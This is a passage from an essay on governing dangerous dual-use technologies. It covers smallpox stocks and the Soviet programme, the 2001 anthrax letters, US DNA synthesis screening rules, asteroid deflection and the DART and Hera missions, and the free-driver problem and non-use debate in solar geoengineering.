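It is harder to say whether inspectors would have found the Soviet programme. British and American officials visited Vector and other sites in January 1991, using what Pasechnik had told them. Their hosts evaded most of their questions. But according to later accounts, when the British expert David Kelly asked a technician about his work, the man said he was working on smallpox. WHO allowed the Soviet Union to keep the virus only in Moscow. So a visit could expose a violation, at least when a defector had told the visitors where to go.

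WHO's inspections of the repositories could not have detected the weapons work, because they check only whether the two approved laboratories handle and store the virus safely and securely. According to Alibek, the weapons stockpile was at a military institute, which was never on WHO's list. The approved laboratory could therefore have passed every inspection while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

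Members of the convention spent more than six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. The evasions of 1991 support the first objection, but the technician's answer counts against it. The convention still has no verification system.

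### The anthrax letters

Two months after that decision, someone began posting anthrax to American journalists and senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) first concentrated on Steven Hatfill, a former Army laboratory scientist, who was innocent and later won a settlement of nearly $6 million. It then turned to Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland and had helped with the investigation. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone.

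No court tested that conclusion. The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review the laboratory work. Their committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from. The committee found that genetic tests were consistent with the FBI's view that it came from a flask in Ivins's care, but that the link was less conclusive than the Justice Department had claimed. It took no position on his guilt. The FBI replied that its case had never relied on science alone, and pointed to other evidence such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory before the letters were mailed.

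The attribution to Ivins is therefore plausible but unproven. The case that an insider was responsible is stronger than the case against Ivins in particular, because critics of the FBI mostly argue about which laboratory and which scientist.

This makes it misleading to say that two holders have smallpox, or that one army has a collection of anthrax. An employee who can use the material in secret is also a holder. The FBI said in 2008 that about 100 people had access to the flask. If each of 100 people had a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing such material (an invented figure), Sotos's formula would give a median wait of about 70 years for the first attack. With 1,000 people, the median wait would be about seven years. The American government tightened its background checks after 2001, but it also paid many more laboratories to study dangerous pathogens, which increased the number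 of people with access.

### The dispute over destroying the stocks

Destroying the virus seems the obvious answer to a trusted holder that can cheat and employees who can defect. Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox* gives 1993 as the original date for destruction. The World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body of member states, has put it off ever since. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that in 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed its earlier decisions that the virus should eventually be destroyed. The Assembly did not set a new date.

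Supporters of destruction argue that the stocks are a risk with little remaining benefit. Scientists already have the virus's full genome sequence, and manufacturers can produce the vaccine without the virus. Asher cites a review WHO commissioned in 2010, which found the stocks served no essential public health purpose. *Smallpox eradication*, by the health activist network People's Health Movement, adds that WHO's inspectors keep finding things to improve at both repositories. The network also doubts that countries would share vaccines fairly if the virus escaped.

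Donald Henderson, who had led WHO's campaign, wanted the world to destroy the virus and treat any later possession of it as a crime against humanity. Merely possessing a vial would then have been a violation, as operating an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

Scientists who want to keep the stocks reply that they can still learn from live virus. Joklik made this case in the 1990s in *The Remaining Smallpox Virus Stocks Are Too Valuable to Be Destroyed*, as did Sandakhchiev in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*. Sandakhchiev also wrote that Russia was no longer a military threat and that there were many technical reasons to rank smallpox very low as a weapon. But he was the director of Vector and had run it during the Soviet programme, so although his arguments may still be right, his assurance about weapons isn't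 worth much.

WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) lists two antiviral drugs as results of the research: tecovirimat, which the United States approved for smallpox in 2018, and NIOCH-14, which Russia approved in 2022. Member states also credited the research with helping against mpox, a related disease with almost 125,000 confirmed cases between 2022 and 2024. That benefit is smaller than people had hoped, because tecovirimat did not make mpox sores heal faster in two trials reported in 2024.

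Both sides cite the 2014 discovery of six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a Maryland laboratory. Those who want to keep the virus say it shows that other unknown stocks may exist and that the world needs better drugs in case one escapes. The discovery also shows that the 1983 count depended on laboratories knowing what they had and reporting it truthfully, and that the United States was wrong about its own stocks for 31 years.

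Distrust between the two holders matters less for smallpox than it did for the bomb. A country that destroyed its stock while its rival secretly kept some would not lose a deterrent, because it had no plans to retaliate with smallpox, and it would still have its vaccines. It would mainly lose research, so the dispute is about how much that research is still worth. By 2019 WHO's advisory committee saw no need for live virus in developing vaccines beyond the studies already approved. Its members disagreed about diagnostic tests, but thought the virus was still necessary for developing antiviral drugs. In November 2024, with two drugs approved, the committee recommended developing more. Because a holder can always propose another useful drug, the end of research is a poor deadline for destroying the stocks.

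The side that wants to keep the virus has won for now. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping it, and WHO plans the next review for 2029 or sooner. The Assembly's agenda for May 2026, which People's Health Movement has posted, had no separate item on the stocks.

WHO still supervises both holders of smallpox stocks, even though one of them, the United States, left the organization in January 2026. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* shows that a team visited Vector in November 2025 and another visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026. The American government could presumably have refused the Atlanta inspection, and WHO could have done little about it.

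### A virus that people can make again

In 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta described in a paper how they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company. They wanted to develop a better vaccine, and horsepox is not known to pose a serious danger to people. Critics objected that the paper publicized a way to make smallpox itself. Defenders answered that specialists already knew this was possible.

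Either way, the work weakened the idea that locking up the stocks is enough. Guarding the two collections, in Atlanta and Koltsovo, keeps smallpox from everyone else only if nobody can get the virus without a sample. Once people can make it, the number of potential holders depends on how many have the skills and materials, which guarding the collections can't change.

It also changed the argument about destroying the stocks. Destruction would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone for good, but researchers could also recreate the virus if they ever had a pressing need, so both sides can use the discovery. WHO's 2019 report treated synthetic biology as a reason to reconsider the question. Destruction would still remove the risk of a theft or an accident at the two sites.

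### Screening orders for DNA

Most laboratories buy long pieces of DNA from specialised suppliers, so governments have started to treat them as a checkpoint. To screen an order, a supplier compares it with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the American effort to 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus. Companies began screening voluntarily, and the government guidance in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* recommended screening but did not require it.

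On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers.
- Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
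- They must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

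The policy takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027. The main change, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, is that the government will test the screening systems instead of relying largely on suppliers' assurances. The Soviet case shows why that is an improvement.

The biggest gap is that the rules cover only federally funded work. A privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing, and a future president can rewrite the policy. In June 2026, researchers and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, with audits and simulated attacks to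 test the system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the Senate bill with a House bill early in 2027.

Screening also creates a new holder of sorts, because NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the screening companies will see what many biologists are ordering. This gives them far less power than a stock of smallpox would, but somebody has to oversee it, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns that the industry could capture its regulators. Hopkins also notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers. Suppliers without American customers would not have that incentive.

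## Asteroid deflection as a defence that can become a weapon

People asked whether asteroid deflection was too dangerous before anyone could do it, whereas governments had already built atomic bombs and collected smallpox before they tried to restrict either. In the early 1990s, weapons scientists and astronomers were discussing how to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth, but nobody had ever moved one.

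Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) that the world should wait before developing the means to deflect asteroids, because anyone who can turn an asteroid away from Earth can also turn a harmless one towards it. People now call this the deflection dilemma. Sagan was then probably the best-known astronomer in America, and Ostro studied asteroids at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

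### The natural danger and the one people would add

Sagan and Ostro thought that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. It would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end farming and probably kill more than a billion people. Such impacts are a few hundred thousand years apart on average, so the chance of an impact in the next century is one in a few thousand. Averaged over time, they would kill roughly 3,000 people a year, compared with about 3 million killed by smoking each year at the time.

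Ahrens and Harris (1992) concluded in *Deflection and fragmentation of near-Earth asteroids* that a heavy object launched by rocket could divert an asteroid about 100 metres across, but that only nuclear explosions seemed practical for larger ones. Because a single big explosion might shatter the asteroid, the prudent method was to "herd" it with a series of smaller explosions and measure its orbit after each one.

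The same rockets, bombs and tracking equipment could steer a passing asteroid into Earth. Sagan and Ostro admitted that this would be harder than deflecting one away, but not by orders of magnitude. Their example was the asteroid 1991 OA, which will pass near Earth in 2070. With two other scientists, they calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could make it hit the planet. They knew of no other way a small number of nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation.

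A sensible government would have no reason to steer an asteroid towards Earth, but Sagan and Ostro worried that not every government would be sensible. Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945, and they doubted that the threat of retaliation would have stopped him from using nuclear weapons. They also worried about religious fanatics, people bent on revenge and technicians careless with the controls.

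### Search now, build later

Sagan and Ostro's answer was to search for asteroids but delay the technology for deflecting them until a survey found one to use it on. They considered Spaceguard, a survey proposed by an international team led by David Morrison of NASA, a reasonable precaution. It would use six telescopes to find more than 95% of the asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and would take 30 years and cost $300 million. Deudney (2023), in *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, wrongly says Sagan and Ostro wanted to delay surveying as well.

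Waiting to build a defence adds very little risk, because astronomers can predict a collision many decades ahead once they have measured an asteroid's orbit well. Engineers would have to build a defence only if astronomers found an asteroid that was going to hit. If they found in 2030 that one would hit in 2090, engineers would have 60 years to prepare, with better technology than anyone had in 1994.

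Searching for asteroids is safer than developing ways to deflect them, but it also helps an attacker, because anyone can use the resulting catalogue to choose which asteroids to watch. In 1994, astronomers knew of about 100 kilometre-sized asteroids that crossed Earth's orbit, and only about one a century would come close enough for someone to steer it into Earth. A complete catalogue would list about 2,000, so by the same reasoning one would come close enough about every five years.

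Sagan and Ostro considered two ways of governing deflection technology if someone built it. Several nations could each have it and counterbalance one another, or the UN alone could hold it. They called both ideas "wildly unrealistic at present". Verification also looked hard. An attacker might set off the bombs behind the asteroid, 300 million kilometres away, where nobody was looking, and that would be harder to detect than the illegal uranium mines on Earth that worried Acheson's consultants.

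Canavan, one of the scientists who had helped with the 1991 OA calculation, disagreed about the policy. In *What Can We Do About It?*, he argued that the best defences generally combine detection with interception, that they could justify spending $50–100 million a year, and that deflection experiments were necessary. He worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Sagan and Ostro complained that a three-day workshop there on intercepting asteroids had not produced one clear statement that the technology might be dangerous. They also noted that the idea appealed to parts of the defence establishment just as its budgets were falling. Their suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it doesn't address Canavan's argument about costs.

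### When building early would pay

Suppose N is the chance per century of a natural catastrophe, u is the share of that chance for which the warning would come too late to start building, and e is the share of those late cases that a ready-made system would stop. Building early then prevents a catastrophe with probability N × u × e. If the two disasters are equally bad, it pays only when the added chance of catastrophic misuse, m, is smaller:

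m < N × u × e

From Sagan and Ostro's odds, N is about 1 in 5,000. The late cases are mostly long-period comets, which fall towards the Sun from beyond the outermost planet and give only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard. Chapman (2003), in *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, put long-period comets at perhaps 10%. Nobody knows e, so the 20% below is invented. It is possibly generous, because Sagan and Ostro thought an adequate defence against these comets was probably more than civilisation could afford.

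| Share of the risk that comes with too little warning | Share of those cases a ready system would stop | Largest added misuse risk per century at which building early pays |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 25% | 20% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 100% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10% | 20% | 1 in 250,000 |

Someone who ignored the option of waiting would accept any misuse risk below 1 in 5,000. Counting only cases where a head start matters makes the limit 4 to 50 times stricter. Even in the most lenient row, the limit is only about 1 in 2 million per year.

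The search has since lowered the estimated risk of a natural impact without any deflection. By 2020 astronomers had found about 95% of the asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that one of this size hits Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000, compared with 1 in 6,000 in an average century. The surveys did little to reduce the risk from long-period comets, so the limits in the table still roughly hold.

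Smaller asteroids also arrive with little warning, and far more often. Chapman estimated a 0.2% chance per century of an impact by an asteroid more than 300 metres across, which might kill a million people. Even if every such asteroid came without warning, that would be an expected 2,000 deaths per century. A 1 in 20,000 chance of a comet that kills 1.5 billion people, Sagan and Ostro's rough figure for a global catastrophe, gives an expected 75,000. Smaller asteroids therefore don't change the comparison much, and the equipment needed to move them is much less dangerous.

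### Whether anyone would want such a weapon

The case for waiting depends on how likely misuse is, and the best-developed reply to Sagan and Ostro is that asteroids make poor weapons. But according to Deudney, Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox had proposed "planetoid bombs", the weapon Sagan later warned about, as the ultimate deterrent. Technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it, an idea that Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* traces to Cole and Cox's *Islands in Space* (1964), although Sagan often gets the credit.

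The research organisation RAND examined using asteroids as weapons in *Space Weapons, Earth Wars* (2002). It found that asteroids pass closer than the Moon about 3,600 times as often as they hit Earth, so a small one that someone could divert might come by every few weeks or months. But at least months would pass between the decision and the impact, which would give the opponent time to respond and the attacker's own government time to change its mind. A 1% error in the push could move the impact by about 1,000 kilometres. The infrastructure would cost at least ten times as much as developing nuclear weapons and would be difficult to hide, except perhaps inside a large civilian space programme.

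Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, adds that hitting Earth is harder than missing it. In a rough calculation that ignores gravity and the curve of the orbit, a defender has to change an asteroid's speed by about 2 centimetres per second to shift it by one Earth radius (about 6,400 kilometres) in ten years. An attacker using an asteroid that would have passed halfway to the Moon has to shift it about 30 times as far, and so change its speed by about 30 times as much. Sagan and Ostro probably understated this gap, although an attacker could narrow it by waiting for a closer pass.

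These objections are convincing if the concern is a government that wants a usable weapon. RAND left out asteroids more than a kilometre wide because nobody would believe a threat to cause a mass extinction. But Sagan and Ostro were worried about people who might want a mass extinction. Such a person wouldn't care that the weapon was slow to use in bargaining or worked only once, and an asteroid that size would be a catastrophe wherever it landed. The better reply is that people who want to kill everyone have cheaper options, such as contagious biological weapons. Founders Pledge concedes that military bureaucracies sometimes pursue weapons of doubtful use, citing the Soviet biological programme.

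Defenders could also push the asteroid back, but only if someone other than the attacker can deflect asteroids. That requires several nations to have the technology, which was one of the two arrangements that Sagan and Ostro dismissed. That arrangement looks less unrealistic now that the United States, Europe, Japan and China have all sent spacecraft to asteroids.

Somebody also has to notice that an asteroid has changed course. In Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf points out that surveys concentrate on discovering new objects and don't systematically recheck the orbits of those already catalogued, roughly 30,000 when he wrote. Telescopes do pick up many known asteroids again as they sweep the sky, so astronomers might well notice a changed orbit, but a defence against deliberate misuse shouldn't depend on that.

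An attacker might also take over someone else's mission. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a web-forum version of the Founders Pledge essay, considers whether terrorists or a rogue state could hack a deflection test. It concludes that they would still have trouble aiming the asteroid, because a system designed to push an asteroid off its path can't necessarily steer it into a small target.

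Deudney, a political scientist, agrees that asteroids have little military appeal today, since an impact would ruin the climate for the attacker too. He expects that to change if people settle Mars and come into conflict with Earth. Founders Pledge replies that a civilisation able to settle Mars would have faster and more precise weapons. Nobody can tell yet who is right, and neither forecast gives a reason to build nuclear deflectors early.

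### What DART and Hera found

NASA tried the gentler method first. On 26 September 2022, its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a 580-kilogram spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre-wide asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. The pair was a convenient target because astronomers could measure the effect by timing how often Dimorphos passed in front of or behind Didymos.

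The DART spacecraft's impact shortened the asteroid Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos, which had taken about 12 hours, by 33 minutes, give or take one, according to *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich, 2023). *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) gives a refined figure of 33.24 minutes. The spacecraft's momentum alone would have shortened the orbit by about 7 minutes. The extra push came from rock that flew off the surface and drove the asteroid the other way, like the exhaust of a rocket. Scientists had expected some of this effect but didn't know how large it would be. The impact also slightly changed the path of the two asteroids around the Sun, according to *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025).

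The European Space Agency (ESA) sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to inspect the damage, and it reached the asteroids in late 2026. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) reported on 25 November that Hera's first results showed a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos. ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* (2026) describes one entire side of the asteroid as a flattened crater. Dimorphos used to keep the same face towards Didymos but now tumbles chaotically. Hundreds of boulders, between the size of a football and a washing machine, are moving around the pair. Boulders that small would burn up in Earth's atmosphere, but larger fragments from a real deflection might not.

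Unexpected results are a bigger problem for an attacker than for a defender. If a push is almost five times as strong as the spacecraft's own momentum would give, an asteroid on its way to Earth still misses, probably by more, but an attacker trying to steer an asteroid into Earth would miss too. Hera will study the crater more closely in the coming months, and its measurements should help scientists predict how strongly the next impact will push an asteroid. That will make deflection more reliable, but it will also help an attacker aim more accurately.

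DART was far less capable than the technology that Sagan and Ostro feared. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide has about a thousand times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same impact would change its speed by roughly a thousandth as much. Chapman had recommended starting this way, with asteroids much smaller than those that could end civilisation. The test also supports the case for waiting, because NASA took only about five years to go from preliminary design to impact. Nuclear deflection of a large asteroid would take longer, but there would probably be many decades of warning.

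Governments have mostly done what Sagan and Ostro recommended, since they have paid for the search and nobody has built a fleet of nuclear deflectors. States never agreed to delay deflection, but it had no commercial market and gave no country a military advantage, so there was little temptation to go ahead. This restraint therefore does not show that states can easily agree to delay a dangerous technology. Deudney describes planetary defence as underfunded and slow, and warns that one destructive impact could change that suddenly.

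### Who would decide to move an asteroid

In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. Later that year the UN General Assembly welcomed a plan for two international groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network is a group of observatories and space agencies that share observations and issue warnings. The space agencies in the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group work out what kind of mission could deflect a threatening asteroid.

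The warning network had its first serious case in January 2025, when the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose above 1%. The estimate reached about 3% in February and then fell almost to zero as astronomers refined the orbit. A government that had committed to a deflection in mid-February would have been preparing to push an asteroid that was going to miss Earth.

Neither group owns a spacecraft, and both can only advise. The states that have rockets decide whether to launch a mission. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space. Sagan and Ostro presumed that states would relax the rules to save civilisation, but nobody has agreed on how. The Security Council could adopt a binding decision, unless a permanent member vetoed it.

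The decision could divide countries even if everyone wanted the asteroid gone. Chapman describes a slow deflection, in which a spacecraft pushes gently for months or years while the predicted point of impact moves across the Earth's surface, until it passes the edge and the asteroid misses. If the engine fails halfway, or someone switches it off, the asteroid hits a different country from the one it was heading for. Whoever controls the spacecraft therefore chooses which countries bear that risk. Someone is much more likely to abuse that choice than to attack the whole planet, and the two UN-linked groups have no authority to prevent it.

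It also matters which part of a government is in charge of asteroid deflection. *Planetary Defense* (Garretson and Kaupa, 2008) proposed a lead agency such as US Strategic Command, which controls America's nuclear forces, and suggested that the agency might define policy for the UN as well as the United States. Other countries would have found it hard to tell that programme from a weapons project. The work went instead to NASA, a civilian agency that publishes its results.

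Deudney wants the leading spacefaring states to carry out all future deflection tests together. DART and Hera come fairly close to this, since Europe is inspecting the results of an American test, but China has announced an impact test of its own. Founders Pledge suggests a smaller step: any state that moves an asteroid should tell the others exactly where the asteroid is meant to go. Astronomers in other countries could then check its orbit.

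## Solar geoengineering and control of the world's temperature

Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification (SRM), means reflecting a little sunlight back into space to offset global warming. A state that cooled the planet this way would have to keep doing it for decades, and everyone else would live with the temperature it chose. Deflecting an asteroid, by contrast, is a single act, and if the mission works, life elsewhere goes on as before.

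The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would climb to about 20 kilometres, far above normal air traffic, and release sulphur dioxide, which turns into tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. High-altitude winds would spread the droplets around the world. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect; the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by 0.2 to 0.6 °C in the following year, according to Poulin (2026) in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*.

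The droplets wouldn't remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic. In computer models that Poulin summarizes, using droplets to hold the temperature steady while carbon dioxide rises reduces the world's average rainfall, and the effects differ a lot between regions. Flights that cool one country could therefore damage another country's harvests.

The cooling would be cheap. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, put the cost at roughly $8 billion a year, and Poulin cites estimates of no more than $2.5 billion. For larger programmes, Wake Smith, who studies the aircraft they would need, estimated in 2020 that each degree of cooling would cost about $18 billion a year. Cooling of 1.5 °C would then cost $27 billion a year, less than a third of India's military budget. Tackling global warming itself costs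 around $1 trillion a year, according to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026).

### The free-driver problem

Cutting emissions is expensive and benefits everyone, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Economists call this free riding, and it leads countries to cut too little. Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, described the opposite problem with solar geoengineering. When cooling costs almost nothing, any country can supply it for the whole world. Weitzman called the country that wants the most cooling the free driver, because the world gets the amount that country wants if nobody can easily reverse it.

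Suppose a cold country wants no cooling, a mild country wants 0.5 °C and a hot country wants 1.5 °C. If each can act alone, the hot country will keep adding droplets until the world has cooled by 1.5 °C. If each country's loss is the square of the difference between the cooling it wanted and the cooling it got, the cold country loses 1.5² = 2.25, the mild country loses 1² = 1 and the hot country loses nothing, for a total of 3.25. Cooling the world by 0.67 °C, the average of what the three countries want, would give the lowest possible total, about 1.17.

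With no cooling, the total would be 2.5, so these three countries would be better off if nobody had the technology than if each could use it freely. This depends on the numbers. If the mild country wanted 1 °C, the two totals would swap, and the countries would be better off with a free driver than without the technology.

### Voting on the temperature

A world body could try to set the temperature at the average of what countries say they want, but countries would then have a reason to lie. For example, the hot country could claim to want 4 °C to bring the average to the 1.5 °C it really wants.

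Weitzman proposed that countries vote on how much to cool the planet, in an assembly where each country's votes are proportional to its population. A proposal for more cooling would need three quarters of the votes, and one for less cooling would need only one quarter. A country that wants more cooling gains nothing by exaggerating under this rule, because it casts the same number of votes whether it wants a little more or a lot more.

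The three-quarters threshold comes from a judgement about risk. Weitzman assumed that a degree too much cooling is three times as bad as a degree too little, a ratio he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". A small increase in cooling then harms each person who already has enough three times as much as it helps each person who wants more. It is worthwhile only if the people who want more outnumber the rest by at least three to one, which is a three-quarters majority.

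| Cooling | How the world gets there | Total loss, squared distance | Total loss, Weitzman's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | Weitzman's three-quarters rule | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 °C | Simple majority | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.67 °C | Average of honest wishes | 1.17 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 °C | Each country acts alone | 3.25 | 7.5 |

The table gives the three countries equal populations, so the mild and hot countries have only two thirds of the votes and can't start any cooling. If the cold country had a tenth of the people and the other two split the rest equally, the same rule would give 0.5 °C. Which outcome is best depends on how one measures loss, but letting each country act alone is the worst by both measures.

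Weitzman called his proposal naive and admitted that he had no good answer to why a country would join. In the example, the hot country would give up all its cooling by joining. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so one of the countries best able to defy the assembly would have little say in it. He did see one advantage over emissions talks, since countries could vote on a temperature without first arguing about who pays.

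### Whether one country could really do it

Weitzman thought that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could put up the droplets "if unopposed". Smith told Physics World, in *Could an anti global warming atmospheric spraying program really work*, that dozens of countries could pay for such a programme. But nobody could run one in secret, because the first year alone would take 4,000 flights at unusual altitudes by airliner-sized aircraft, in both hemispheres. Other governments would probably oppose it, and they could respond with sanctions or force.

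Joshua Horton, Smith and David Keith asked in 2025 which countries could cool the world by 1 °C by the middle of the century. According to the abstract in the Salata Institute's *New paper*, this would take a hundred or more specialized aircraft. Only ten states could manage that, and only the United States and China could do it against strong opposition. A headline summary from the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise says that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the world's temperature.

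A lone country therefore has less power than it has in Weitzman's model. Cooling has to be kept up every year, which gives opponents repeated chances to stop it. If the hot country in the example is small and has no allies, it probably won't get the 1.5 °C it wants.

An operator of solar geoengineering needs consent only from countries that could stop its flights, and these may not be the countries the flights would harm. In a 2013 model by Katharine Ricke and two colleagues, a coalition strong enough to cool the planet had a reason to exclude other countries, since new members would want a say over the temperature. Weak countries would still have some influence. *The Geoengineering Put* suggests that a credible threat to act alone could push other countries into a joint programme first.

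### What happens if the cooling stops

The droplets offset warming but don't remove the greenhouse gases that cause it. If emissions continue while the aircraft fly, the amount of offset warming grows. If the flights stop, most of that warming arrives within years, an effect called termination shock. For example, if a programme had offset 1 °C of warming that built up over 50 years, and all of it returned in ten, the world would warm five times as fast as it would have without geoengineering. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) adds that the sudden increase in sunlight would release stored carbon and cause further warming.

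Termination shock makes the world depend on whoever runs the system. In the first year, other countries can demand that the flights stop, but fifty years later they need them to continue, even if they never agreed to them. The operator can then ask for something in return for continuing. A sudden stop would hurt the operator too, which makes a threat to stop less believable, but a war or financial collapse could end the programme without anyone choosing to. *The Geoengineering Put* compares geoengineering to a put option, a contract that limits an investor's losses. Cooling limits the damage from warming, but the risk of catastrophe accumulates while the programme runs.

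Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that people overestimate the danger of solar geoengineering stopping suddenly. The droplets stay in the air for months, so another country would have time to take over, and spare aircraft would be cheap compared with the damage they could prevent. Few governments would try to stop a country that was preventing a disaster, so any of the ten capable states might take over. Their argument is good if somebody has already built the spare aircraft and whatever stopped the first programme hasn't disabled the others.

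A smaller programme would also produce a smaller shock. *Counter-Geoengineering* describes a proposal by Douglas MacMartin and others for deployment that is "temporary, moderate and responsive". But later governments would have to keep it moderate, and it could be temporary only if the world also cut its emissions.

### Cancelling another country's cooling

A country that disliked the new temperature might try counter-geoengineering, which means reversing the change, for example by releasing a powerful greenhouse gas. Nobody has built a system for this, and Weitzman assumed that it would be difficult. He noted that his model would have no defined outcome if it were easy.

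The cold country in the example could counter 1.5 °C of cooling with 1.5 °C of warming, and the hot country could then double its flights. The temperature would end up where the hot country wanted it, but with 3 °C of cooling in place instead of 1.5 °C. If the flights stopped, the shock would be twice as large.

The threat of cancellation might still help, much as some strategists hope rival AI projects will deter each other. Daniel Heyen, Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz modelled this in 2019 and found that counter-geoengineering prevents the free driver from simply getting its way. Depending on how much their preferred temperatures differ, countries may fight an escalating contest that leaves them worse off, agree to leave the climate alone, or cooperate on a shared level of cooling.

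### The case for a non-use agreement

In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and other academics proposed that governments agree not to use solar geoengineering at all. Governments that joined would make five promises:

- Stop public funding for developing the technology.
- Ban outdoor experiments on their territory.
- Refuse to grant patents.
- Never deploy the technology, even if someone else develops it.
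- Oppose it as a policy option in international institutions.

Their best argument is mainly political. A fair system would have to give every country a real say over the temperature and last for decades, and no existing institution could do that. Weitzman struggled to explain why countries would join his assembly, which supports this argument. They also fear that the prospect of cheap cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

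African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in July 2025. *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, from the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign, counts nearly sixty countries in favour of such an agreement or something similar. Most are African, so the count depends heavily on the ministers' joint decision. Their support for non-use is still awkward for people who defend geoengineering as a way to help hot, poor countries. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (November 2026) reports on researchers who argue that the precautionary approach in international law also supports non-use.

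### The case for governed research

Supporters of research reply that a desperate government may start cooling the planet regardless of what others have promised, and that countries without their own experts would then have to rely on that government's account of the effects. Hassan and Thompson (2025), in *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*, heard this concern from activists and youth groups in Nairobi. One of them said, "Not talking about it doesn't stop it from being decided somewhere else." Hassan and Thompson work for a group that promotes discussion of solar geoengineering, but they accept that research isn't neutral, because it creates careers and institutions that can influence later decisions.

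In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) writes that scientists have published on solar geoengineering since the 1960s but still can't say whether anyone could use it responsibly. Her organization, Reflective, has planned 45 research activities to find out. Most current knowledge comes from computer models, which can create false confidence, according to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* cites a list of 14 outdoor experiments planned or carried out since 2008. Researchers have completed three of them.

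Both sides oppose a country acting alone, so they mostly disagree about how much harm waiting would do. Delaying the dangerous part of asteroid defence carried little risk, because astronomers would probably have decades of warning. But global warming is already happening, and Poulin cites some estimates that the equipment for stratospheric injection would take two decades to develop. A non-use agreement would bind only the countries that joined it, and the United States and China would be the most important members. The case is stronger for researching what the droplets would do and how to detect them than for building aircraft, which would also help a country that wanted to act alone.

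### The failed UN resolution

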